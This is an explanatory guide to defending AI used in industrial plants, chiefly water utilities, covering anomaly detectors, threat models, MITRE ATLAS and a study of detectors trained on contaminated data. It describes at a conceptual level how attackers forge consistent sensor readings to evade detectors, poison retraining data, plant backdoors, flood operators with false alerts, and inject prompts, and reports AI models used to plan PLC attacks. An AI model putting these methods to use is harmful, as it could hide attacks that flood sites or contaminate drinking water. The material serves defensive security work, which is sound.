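# Protecting AI in operational technology from attack: training, deployment and monitoring

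## Operational technology, the AI used in it, and how that AI can be attacked

Operational technology (OT) is the programmable equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as water treatment, electricity distribution or the movement of parts along an assembly line. An industrial control system, a common kind of OT, consists of the sensors, actuators, controllers and supervisory software that run an industrial process. Engineers have used statistical models and machine learning in these systems for many years. Machine learning software infers its rules from recorded data. More recently, engineers have added large language models, which read and write ordinary text. False readings can mislead both conventional control software and learned models, but an attacker can also influence a learned model's rules by tampering with its training data.

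### From a tank sensor to a model

In a water treatment plant, a level sensor measures the depth of water in a storage tank, say 2.40 metres, and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed control loop. The PLC compares the reading with the level the operators have set and opens or closes the inlet valve accordingly, none of which requires AI. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the cycle time of such loops as anything from milliseconds to minutes.

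The PLC also sends the reading to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the software operators use to monitor and command many controllers. From there it goes into the historian, the database that stores the plant's past sensor readings and equipment states. Models are trained on months of readings from the historian, and a model that monitors the plant live usually gets its readings from SCADA.

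The PLC and the model may not receive the same number. If an attacker alters the reading between the PLC and SCADA, the valve works as before and only the operators and the model receive the false number. Erba, Taormina and colleagues study an attacker in this position in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019). They note that malware on the historian server, or on the machine that runs the detector, could serve the same purpose. Old field devices make the alteration easier because many support neither authentication nor encryption. A reading forged at the sensor reaches the PLC as well.

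Hazardous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Traditionally, this equipment has its own sensors, logic and valves and no link to the rest of the control system, although NIST notes that some modern designs exchange data with the control system.

### Where the AI sits

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from 0, at the physical process, to 5, in the corporate offices. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide that matches uses of AI to these levels.

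| Purdue level | Equipment | Typical role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that models learn from |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens | Anomaly detection: early signs of trouble in equipment |
| 3 | Historian and site-wide supervision | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
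| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and business data |

Predictive maintenance means estimating from past readings when a machine will need service. Forecasting, such as predicting tomorrow's water demand, fits at level 3 as long as an operator reads the forecast and decides what to do. If software sets the pumps directly from the forecast, the model is part of the control system, whatever server it runs on. Language-model assistants typically sit at levels 4 and 5 and work on data exported from the plant. This separates them from the controllers, but an engineer who follows an assistant's bad advice still introduces the error into the plant.

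The Purdue level is therefore only a rough guide to how much damage a wrong output can do. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experimental agent for responding to intrusions. The agent trains on 14 days of network traffic and uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process. Rebooting is routine in an office but, according to NIST's guide, usually unacceptable in OT, where many processes run continuously and owners plan outages days or weeks ahead. Anyone able to change those six counts could, in principle, lead the agent to cause an outage or withhold a response that the plant needed.

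### How an autoencoder detector works

An anomaly detector is a model that learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alert when readings depart from it. Much of the research on attacking plant AI concerns one design, the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original readings from them. Engineers train it on records of normal operation, so it learns how signals move together (when the tank fills, the pressure at its base rises). It rebuilds familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones poorly, and the detector raises an alert when the difference between the rebuilt and actual readings is large.

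The usual measure is the mean squared error. For *n* signals with readings *x* and reconstructions *x̂*, the detector computes:

error = (1/*n*) × Σ (*x̂ᵢ* − *xᵢ*)²

Suppose a detector monitors a tank's level, inflow, outflow and base pressure, each scaled from 0 to 1. In normal operation, the readings are 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60, and the autoencoder returns 0.61, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.59. Each value differs from its reading by 0.01, so the mean squared error is 0.0001.

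Now an attacker forces the inlet open and forges the level reading to stay at 0.60 while the tank fills. The readings become 0.60, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.90. No training record combined a moderate level with such high pressure, so the autoencoder returns values closer to its training data, which are 0.78, 0.80, 0.54 and 0.76. The squared differences are 0.0324, 0.0100, 0.0016 and 0.0196, which average to about 0.016.

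A single large error may be a sensor glitch, so the detector alerts only when the error stays above a threshold for a whole window of readings. Suppose the threshold is 0.005, the window is three readings, and a reading arrives every minute. A glitch at 10:01 gives an error of 0.008, but the error falls to 0.0002 at 10:02, so the detector doesn't alert. The attack begins at 10:03 and produces errors of 0.006, 0.011 and 0.016, so the detector alerts at 10:05. A longer window would reduce false alarms further, but the tank would have more time to overflow before the alert.

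In this example, an attacker who forges only the level creates a contradiction with the pressure. To stay hidden, the attacker must also forge enough of the other readings, and forge them consistently, to bring the error back under 0.005.

### Scoring a detector

Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector catches, and the false-negative rate is the share that it misses. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. In a test with 20 attacks, a detector might raise 25 alerts, 15 that each catch a different attack and 10 that are false. Recall is then 15/20, or 0.75, the false-negative rate is 0.25, and precision is 15/25, or 0.60. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

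These scores depend on what the testers counted. Erba and colleagues, for example, describe detectors that classify every time step as normal or under attack. Recall per time step can differ considerably from recall per attack, because one long, easily detected attack may account for most of the attack time steps. A low error rate can also still produce many false alarms. A detector that judges one reading a second makes 86,400 judgements a day, so an error rate of one in a thousand on normal readings means about 86 false flags a day before any window rule reduces them. The CISA guide warns that such alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

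Three collections of data from water systems recur in the research:

- SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant in Singapore. Its best-known recording covers eleven days, seven of normal running and four during which researchers attacked it.
- WADI (Water Distribution) is a companion installation that imitates a city's distribution network. Erba and colleagues work with 82 of its sensors.
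- BATADAL (the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) was a research competition. Its data come from a simulated distribution network.

Because these datasets are public, different teams can compare detectors on the same attacks. But researchers designed the attacks, all three systems handle water, and none of the data follow a commercial plant through years of wear, repairs and changing demand. A detector's score on SWaT is therefore, by itself, little evidence of how well it would work in a refinery.

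### Attacks by stage of the model's life

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, numbered AI 100-2. NIST plans to revise it as the field develops, but the OECD's register of AI policies still listed the March 2025 edition when an analyst updated the entry in May 2026 (OECD, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). The taxonomy treats predictive AI, which includes detectors and forecasters, separately from generative AI, which includes language models. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, by the attacker's goal (making the system unusable, making it wrong, or extracting private information from it), and by what the attacker knows and can control.

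**Training.** In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data or the model during training so that the trained model fails in the way the attacker wants. The attacker may add or change training records, or may change the model's parameters directly, for example through a supplier. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall, which ordinary test scores usually reveal. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the model can still perform well on the test set. For example, a poisoned detector might miss only the overflow of one particular tank.

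Contamination is the broader term for wrong or mislabelled records in training data, whether they got there by attack or by accident. If a sensor sticks and the historian stores a week of its readings under the label "normal", those readings are contamination. They can affect the model in the same way as deliberately forged records, and an engineer who finds them may not know at first whether they came from an attack or an accident.

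Training also rarely ends when the model goes into use. Pumps wear, sensors lose calibration and operators change the product. This gradual change, called drift, makes a trained model less accurate, so owners retrain it on recent data. Vassilev and colleagues single out attack detectors in industrial control systems as a case where retraining gives an attacker an opportunity. The attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor while the plant gathers data for retraining, and so get the next version of the detector to accept those signals as normal.

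**Training and use together.** A backdoor is hidden behaviour, inserted during training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In a plant, the trigger might be an unusual but harmless combination of valve positions. The taxonomy lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the model later reads. However, an attacker who can change the training code can insert a backdoor without controlling the training data, and so can a contractor who trains the model for the owner.

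**Use.** Evasion means altering a trained model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output. The forged tank level is an attempt at evasion, and it fails because it doesn't match the pressure.

Model extraction means learning a model's structure or parameters, usually by submitting many queries and studying the outputs. It rarely harms the plant directly, but an attacker who has a copy of the detector can privately test ways to evade it before attacking.

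Prompt injection, an attack specific to language models, places text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The taxonomy separates direct attacks, in which attackers enter the text themselves, from indirect ones, in which the text arrives inside material the model reads for someone else. In a plant, that material could be a maintenance log, an equipment manual or a supplier's email.

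### What the attacker knows

Researchers label experiments by how much the attacker knows about the model, and these labels are important for judging the results. A white-box attacker knows the model fully. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard white-box tests as a way to find the worst case and black-box attacks as the most practical kind.

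This scheme is harder to apply to plants. In the usual black-box experiment, the attacker queries the model repeatedly, adjusting the input each time. Erba and colleagues rule that out because each query to a plant's attack detector might set off the alarm. Their black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses some form of deep learning, and learns what normal readings look like by eavesdropping on sensor traffic. This attacker knows less about the model than the standard definition allows, but has considerably more access to the plant's network. They also limit how many readings the attacker can change. Someone who has compromised a single PLC can forge readings only from the sensors wired to it.

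### What is different about a plant

The best-known attacks on AI target images. An attacker changes pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In a plant, forged readings have to be consistent with physics to go undetected. Water that flows into a tank must raise the level, and a forged reading has to agree, now and over the following minutes, with every related reading that the attacker does not control. This is an obstacle for careless attackers. In Erba and colleagues' tests, even replaying a recording of normal operation, long assumed to be a powerful attack, backfired unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the signals. But physical constraints may not stop an attacker who has learned the same correlations as the detector.

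A model that takes part in control must answer within the control cycle. An attacker forging readings live must also compute each forgery before the next sample, which may be 10 milliseconds away. The taxonomy includes attacks designed to slow a model down, which researchers have so far demonstrated on image and language models. Delay matters more in control than in a chatbot, because a late command to a valve can be as bad as a wrong one.

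NIST puts the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers. Much of the equipment that supplies data to a new model was therefore never designed to prove that its readings are genuine, and often lacks the computing power to do so. Fixes are also slow, because the vendor and the owner both have to test an update, the owner may have to schedule an outage to install it, and the system may need to be revalidated afterwards. Replacing a compromised model, which a software company can do in an afternoon, may therefore take a plant weeks, during which it may have to run without one.

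Most important, errors in OT can injure people and damage the environment. NIST therefore concludes that any security measure "that impairs safety is unacceptable." A detector that shuts down a process on a false alarm, or a security check that delays a controller, can itself be hazardous. Most AI security research has not had to meet such a strict standard, and it offers few guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in modern cryptography. The evidence for most defences is experimental, and a better attack can overturn it.

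### The public record of attacks

A news search in late 2026 found no publicly documented attack on the AI of a working plant. The search did not cover incident databases, so it does not show that no attack has happened. Attacks can also go unrecognized, because successful evasion of a detector triggers no alert, and an operator who notices a model performing badly has good reason to suspect drift first.

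Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning outside industry: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could send them. A plant's historian is not open to the public, which makes poisoning harder, but a model that retrains automatically on historian data has the same weakness. The evidence on evasion suggests that attackers use simple methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. If industrial attackers behave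 similarly, testing against crude forgeries is as important as testing against the sophisticated ones common in research papers.

The nearest precedent inside a plant is the Stuxnet malware, which involved no machine learning. It altered the speed of nuclear centrifuges and, as Erba and colleagues recount, falsified the reported sensor readings so that monitoring would not detect the change. Attackers have therefore already hidden a real physical attack from monitoring, but hiding one from a learned detector has so far been shown in experiments, including on a real industrial testbed.

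Reports of attackers using AI against plants are far more common, but they describe a different threat. In August 2026 CISA and other US agencies warned that attackers were preparing to exploit Siemens PLCs in the United States with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, the activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attack. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's model Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs that water utilities use. In both cases the AI is the attacker's tool and the target is an ordinary controller, so a plant that uses no AI faces the same threat.

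Attacking a plant's own models by forging sensor traffic or tampering with the historian generally requires access to the plant's network, which used to take skill and patience to get. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory, where AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one, they went from a compromised outer perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. That figure may not hold in a defended plant. Still, an owner who relies on the difficulty of reaching the network to protect a detector or its training data has less reason to do so than a few years ago.

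## Deciding whether to use AI and writing the threat model

CISA and its partners' guide matching uses of AI to Purdue levels also advises owners on whether to use AI in a plant at all. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and published it on December 3, 2025. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it. BP and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed, as did five companies that sell networking or security products: Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks.

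The guidance covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, though owners may also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff will need.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain, which means assessing the business case, the data, the vendors and the difficulties of integration.
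3. Establish governance and assurance, so that people know who is responsible and the organisation tests the system.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can supervise the AI and the process can run without it.

Following the guidance is voluntary, and it leaves existing legal duties unchanged.

The agencies tell owners to protect their data against deliberate and accidental poisoning, to include poisoning and adversarial inputs (the altered inputs used in evasion) in their threat models, and to have testers attack the AI regularly. But they give no test procedure for either attack and no robustness threshold, such as the largest share of forged readings that a detector may miss. An owner could follow every recommendation and still not know whether forged readings from one sensor would defeat the detector. Owners have to set their own robustness standard, and they need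 to define the attacker first.

### Whether a simpler method would do

Before pursuing AI, owners should check whether an established technology already meets the need. The agencies want that comparison to cover security, performance, complexity, cost, the effect on physical safety and the organisation's capacity to maintain an AI system. AI may need extra servers and data connections, which give an attacker more to target. When it announced the guidance, NSA (2025) said owners should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies also think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

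The guidance illustrates such an assessment with a fictional case about an industrial generator. The organisation wants a model that uses sensor readings and maintenance records to detect likely failures 30 days in advance. Its success metrics are a 25% reduction in downtime, a 15% reduction in maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The organisation also wants false alarms to be rare and sets security requirements, including a log of every access to the data.

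The case lists only one risk, which is that the organisation might replace equipment too early and waste money. It omits the opposite error, in which the model gives no warning and the generator fails in service. An attacker might want to cause that error, and the success metrics might not reveal it. Suppose a site has ten generators that together lose 400 hours a year to downtime. With the model, this falls to 280 hours, 60 of which come from a generator whose warnings an attacker suppressed. Downtime has still fallen by 30%, so the project meets its target.

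The case also leaves out the comparison with simpler methods that the agencies recommend. Its goal is already an "AI-powered" solution, and it doesn't mention alternatives such as a fixed vibration limit or servicing after a set number of running hours. An owner who uses the case as a template should add a simpler method and the possibility of a missed failure, and state how many missed failures the site can tolerate.

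### A fictional water utility

A small fictional water utility has one storage tank, which is 4 metres deep with a floor area of 300 square metres. A PLC keeps the level near 2.40 metres. Customers draw 4.5 cubic metres a minute, and the inlet can supply up to 10.5. With the inlet fully open, the level rises by (10.5 − 4.5) / 300 = 0.02 metres a minute, so the tank overflows after 80 minutes. With the inlet shut, the level falls by 0.015 metres a minute, and the tank is empty after 160 minutes.

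The utility is considering an autoencoder detector like the one in the earlier example. It would read the same four signals from SCADA, compute a score every minute and alert an operator after three scores in a row above 0.005. The utility would retrain it each month on recent historian data.

Two rules from basic physics would catch many of the same problems. Water exerts about 9.8 kilopascals per metre of depth, so the level and pressure readings should agree. The level should also change by the difference between inflow and outflow, divided by the floor area. If the inlet is fully open and the reported level stays at 2.40 metres, the reported and expected levels differ by 10 centimetres after five minutes. An engineer can check both rules by hand, and neither uses training data that an attacker could poison.

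An attacker who forges all four readings consistently can still defeat the rules, and one who reaches the PLC may be able to change rules stored there. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US agencies, describes attackers who altered PLC programs in this way. They disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without warning operators. A float switch with its own alarm, separate from the PLC and the network, would not depend on that logic or on the four readings. But a switch at 3.8 metres would trigger the alarm only ten minutes before the tank overflows.

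For a single tank, the rules and float switches are probably enough. A model becomes more useful when a utility has dozens of tanks and pumps, because engineers cannot write and maintain a rule for every combination of readings. Suppose this utility plans to expand, so it keeps the rules and switches and installs the detector on its one tank to find out whether the detector catches anything they miss.

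### Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of how someone might attack a system and what would happen as a result. In a plant, it makes sense to start from the physical outcome, because the same wrong output can be trivial in one process and dangerous in another.

**The function and its worst outcome.** The utility's detector warns an operator when the tank's readings are inconsistent. It doesn't control anything, so a missed alert does harm only if something is also wrong with the tank. An overflow could flood the site, but an empty tank is probably worse. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint alert with the US Environmental Protection Agency, says that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

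Such outcomes have already occurred. Water utilities in at least seven states reported attacks to the FBI in late July 2026, and the effects included flooding and loss of pressure. CISA (2026) reported that such attacks had led to boil-water notices. The attackers locked operators out of PLCs, and neither agency mentions AI, but a hidden attack on the tank could have the same physical results.

The utility can also use the outcome to work out how quickly the detector must alert. If an operator needs an hour to reach the site and move the valves by hand, the detector has to alert within 20 minutes of an attacker opening the inlet fully, or within 100 minutes of an attacker shutting it. These limits provide part of the standard that the guidance lacks.

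**What the attacker can alter.** An attacker's position determines which equipment receives false data and when:

| What the attacker can alter | What the PLC receives | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| The level sensor | A false level | It receives the false level with three true readings, which may not match |
| The network between the PLC and SCADA | True readings | It may receive false values for all four signals |
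| The historian | True readings | It works normally until the next retraining, then may accept abnormal readings |
| The retraining pipeline | True readings | Its next version may have altered rules or a higher threshold, even if the historian is intact |
| The supplier's model or updates | True readings | It may contain a backdoor, which other customers' detectors may share |

An attacker who forges the level at the sensor can make the PLC empty or overfill the tank. An attacker at any of the other positions can mislead the detector but needs another way to move the inlet valve. The threat model should therefore record both the physical attack and the concealment. Defenders who plan only for the detector could overlook the easiest place to stop the attack.

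Forged readings have a precedent in the water industry. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an entry in the US non-profit research organisation's catalogue of attack methods, includes the Maroochy Water Breach, in which the attacker used a two-way radio to send false data and instructions to pumping stations and a central computer. Equipment may also be easier to reach than its owner thinks. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in one month, most commonly through PLCs connected directly to cellular modems. CISA warned that vendors and integrators sometimes install such modems without documenting them, so the utility should look for them on site as well as in its network diagrams.

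In the campaign attributed to Iranian-affiliated attackers, the intruders copied project files from PLCs before altering them. These files contain control logic, so it would be unwise to assume that an attacker doesn't understand the process. An attacker can also learn how a commercial detector works by reading the supplier's documents or buying the product.

The utility therefore plans for a grey-box attacker who knows the control logic, knows that the detector is an autoencoder and has recorded several weeks of normal readings, but does not have the trained parameters. It assumes a white-box attacker for attacks through the retraining pipeline or the supplier, because anyone with that access could probably copy the model.

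**What the attacker wants.** The attacker may want to hide a physical attack, cause false alarms or bring about a harmful action. MITRE's entry covers the first two goals: forged readings can make a process look normal, or can suggest other faults that distract operators from the real one. False alarms can also prepare for a later attack if operators learn to ignore the detector. A harmful action seems unlikely here because the detector only sends alerts, but an operator who believes a false overflow alert might shut the inlet and drain the tank. If the utility lets alerts shut the inlet automatically, a single false alert could have the same effect, so the utility would have to revise the threat model before making that change.

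The utility can now describe specific attacks and decide what counts as an adequate defence against each:

1. An attacker on the network shuts the inlet and forges the readings so that the tank appears normal. The detector, or another check, must alert the operator within 100 minutes.
2. An attacker adds false records to the historian so that the retrained detector will accept a forged level. The utility must discover this before the new version goes into use.
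3. An attacker causes false alerts for several nights and shuts the inlet once the operator has stopped responding. The utility must investigate any cluster of false alerts before anyone silences the detector.

The first of these has a time limit that testers can check directly. The other two depend partly on what people do, so a good score on recorded attacks would not show that the utility is ready for either.

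### Using ATLAS beside ATT&CK

MITRE's catalogues provide standard names for the steps in these attacks. ATT&CK, its general catalogue of cyberattacks, classifies the steps by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at each step, and technique, which is how the attacker pursues it. It has separate matrices, or tables of tactics and techniques, for business networks (the Enterprise matrix) and industrial control systems. The industrial matrix had 12 tactics and 78 techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

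MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, does the same for attacks on AI. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK and intends people to use the two together.

The joint guidance recommends using ATLAS in addition to the Enterprise matrix but does not mention MITRE's industrial matrix. A plant needs the industrial matrix too, because it includes tactics for disabling safety functions and manipulating a physical process, which ATLAS lacks. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) combines all three because an incident can begin in a business network, continue with an attack that blinds a detector and end with damage to the process.

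For the utility's hidden-drain attack, the entries might be:

| Step | Catalogue | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker reaches a PLC through an exposed modem | ATT&CK, industrial | Internet Accessible Device (T0883) |
| The attacker forges the readings sent to SCADA | ATT&CK, industrial | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message (T1692.002) |
| The forged readings keep the detector's error below its threshold | ATLAS | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
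| The attacker shuts the inlet | ATT&CK, industrial | Impair Process Control, a tactic (TA0106) |

The attack through the historian corresponds to Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) in ATLAS, and the false alerts correspond to Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046). The utility can use these names to search for matching defences and to compare its threat model with government advisories, many of which use ATT&CK's numbers. One defence in the ATT&CK entry for forged reporting messages, for example, is to compare a device's reported value with an independent measurement. The utility could do this with another level sensor on separate wiring.

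ATLAS also labels each technique by maturity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that users can filter the catalogue by these labels to separate emerging threats from mature ones. MITRE rates both Evade AI Model and Training Data Poisoning as "Realized", the label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. But the ratings cover AI in every industry, so they do not show that anyone has used either technique against a plant. They also do not show how well an attack would work on a particular detector.

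MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a threat model should record which release it is based on. ATLAS usually assumes that a black-box attacker can query the model, which may not be true in a plant. The utility should therefore state separately whether an attacker can submit readings and whether the attacker can see the resulting scores.

### What to demand of a supplier

Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a plant can acquire a model without having decided to use one. The agencies advise owners to negotiate the following terms with suppliers, and the utility can adapt them to its detector:

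- The supplier discloses any AI in its products, including what it does and where the model runs. For the utility, this should cover later updates that add AI to existing equipment.
- The supplier provides a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a product. The standard minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so the utility should also ask where the model came from and what data trained it.
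- The contract states where the supplier stores plant data, how it encrypts and transmits the data, and whether it may train models on them. Otherwise the utility's readings could end up in a model that the supplier sells to others.
- The supplier tells customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes further than ordinary vulnerability notices, since a model can behave unsafely without any flaw in its code.
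- The product can run on site, or at least without a continuous connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud. The utility can check this by disconnecting the detector during acceptance tests.
- The operator can switch AI features off. The utility should try this too, and confirm that the PLC, the float switches and the ordinary alarms still work.

The list does not include proof that the model resists attack, although elsewhere the agencies tell owners to conduct security audits or obtain proof that the vendor has. An audit of passwords and network access would reveal little about forged readings. The utility should ask which signals the supplier's testers altered, what the testers knew about the model and how many attacks the detector missed. It should also make acceptance depend on the 20- and 100-minute limits.

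The contract must also specify who does the monthly retraining and who can approve a new version. If the supplier retrains the model remotely, its connection gives attackers another route to both the model and the plant. The FBI noticed that several victims of the July attacks had similar network setups provided by third parties, and warned that this could let attackers repeat a successful attack on other customers. The utility should ask the supplier for a list of every connection it installs, and ask whether other customers' systems use the same setup or credentials.

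## Protecting the first training data

The utility's detector will learn only from records that someone has labelled normal, so if those records include an attack, it will learn to treat that attack as normal.

### How attack records end up labelled "normal"

Engineers usually assemble training data from historian exports, alarm logs and operators' notes, with scripts that clean and join the files, rather than taking it straight from the sensors. A mistake at any of these points doesn't affect the running process. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways attack records can get into the training data: nobody labels the attack, the label covers the wrong period, or someone merges an export from the attack period into the normal archive. An intruder or a faulty script may also change values already stored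 in the historian.

Suppose an intruder holds the utility's inlet fully open from 14:00 to 15:00 one summer day. The level rises from 2.40 to 3.60 metres, below the float switch at 3.8 metres, so no alarm sounds. If nobody notices, 60 one-minute records of the attack enter the archive as normal operation.

Attack records can get into the training data even if an operator notices the attack. The operator logs it in local time, but the historian uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is two hours behind. An analyst who deletes 14:00 to 15:00 from the export removes a normal hour and keeps the attack. Deleting the correct hour is not enough either, because the tank takes another 80 minutes to return to 2.40 metres, even with the inlet shut. A detector trained on the records from those 80 minutes would treat a tank at 3.5 metres with a closed inlet as normal.

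Merging data files is just as easy to get wrong. The SWaT dataset has separate files for normal days and attack days, so a script that reads every file in the folder would train the model on both.

Accidental contamination is common even in the benchmarks researchers use to compare detectors. According to *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026), 122 of the 259 files in the YAHOO benchmark have anomalies in their training portion. In another benchmark, TODS, about 74% of the training windows contain at least one anomalous point. The share of anomalous points may be much lower because the windows overlap. If a detector reads 30 records at a time, one bad record appears in 30 windows. A plant's archive, which nobody has prepared for research, is unlikely to be cleaner.

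According to *IMPACT* (2026), a detector trained on contaminated data usually accepts new anomalies that resemble the contaminating ones, which raises its false-negative rate. An attacker who wants to hide a particular attack therefore benefits most from training data that already contains it.

### Eleven detectors on contaminated SWaT data

Ozbek's team, at Ontario Tech University in Canada, published its measurements of this effect in August 2026. The researchers trained 11 kinds of detector on normal SWaT records, first clean and then contaminated in three ways:

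- Random injection adds attack records, chosen at random, to the normal ones.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise leaves the number of records unchanged and slightly alters the readings in some normal ones.

The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. The team ran every combination with three random seeds, which made 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. It kept the validation and test data uncontaminated. The team used the validation data, which had correct labels for both normal and attack records, to set a new alert threshold for each trained model.

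The table gives each detector's F1 score and false-negative rate after clean training, and its largest fall in F1 across the 12 combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 0.20 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Crowding around a record compared with that around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.14 | 0.660 |
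| Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) | Spread of the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.20 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.20 | 0.302 |
| K-nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.23 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.29 | 0.068 |
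| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error in rebuilding a record from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.31 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) | Rarity of each reading in that signal's histogram | 0.771 | 0.34 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based LOF | Distance from the main clusters | 0.754 | 0.39 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.42 | 0.000 |
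| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from the centre of the most typical records | 0.726 | 0.32 | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage. At 1%, it cut the F1 score of LOF from 0.876 to 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305 and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.881 to 0.440. At their worst, LOF, KNN and ABOD scored between 0.20 and 0.22. Attack records make up about 12% of the test data, so a detector that raised an alert on every record would also score about 0.22.

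The score of the plain autoencoder, the design closest to the utility's, fell more gradually, to 0.566 at 10% random injection. Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage at first, but at 10% it severely degraded LOF, KNN and ABOD. Feature noise had little effect, but it was small, at 15% of each signal's standard deviation. This test does not cover a sensor that reads consistently high for a month.

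Isolation forest performed no worse when its training data was contaminated. But it missed 42% of attack records even when trained on clean data, so its stability is little use to an owner who needs to catch those attacks.

### Why neighbour-based detectors failed

KNN scores a record by its distance to the fifth-nearest record in the training data. In the tank attack from the autoencoder example, the scaled readings are 0.60, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.90. If the nearest normal records read 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60, the distance is √(0.40² + 0.30²), or 0.50, which is large enough for an alert. But if the training data also includes five records from an earlier attack of the same kind, each 0.01 away from the new record in every signal, the fifth-nearest record is only 0.02 away, and the detector treats the attack as normal.

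LOF and ABOD use different arithmetic but also compare a record with a few neighbours. PCA summarises all the records together. If 1% of the training records have a pressure of 0.90 and the rest average 0.60, the overall average moves by only 0.003, and the main directions of variation usually move little too. In HBOS, the readings near 0.90 fill a previously empty part of the histogram, but they remain rare. Isolation forest builds each of its 100 trees from 256 randomly chosen records. At 1% contamination, only two or three of those 256 would come from an attack.

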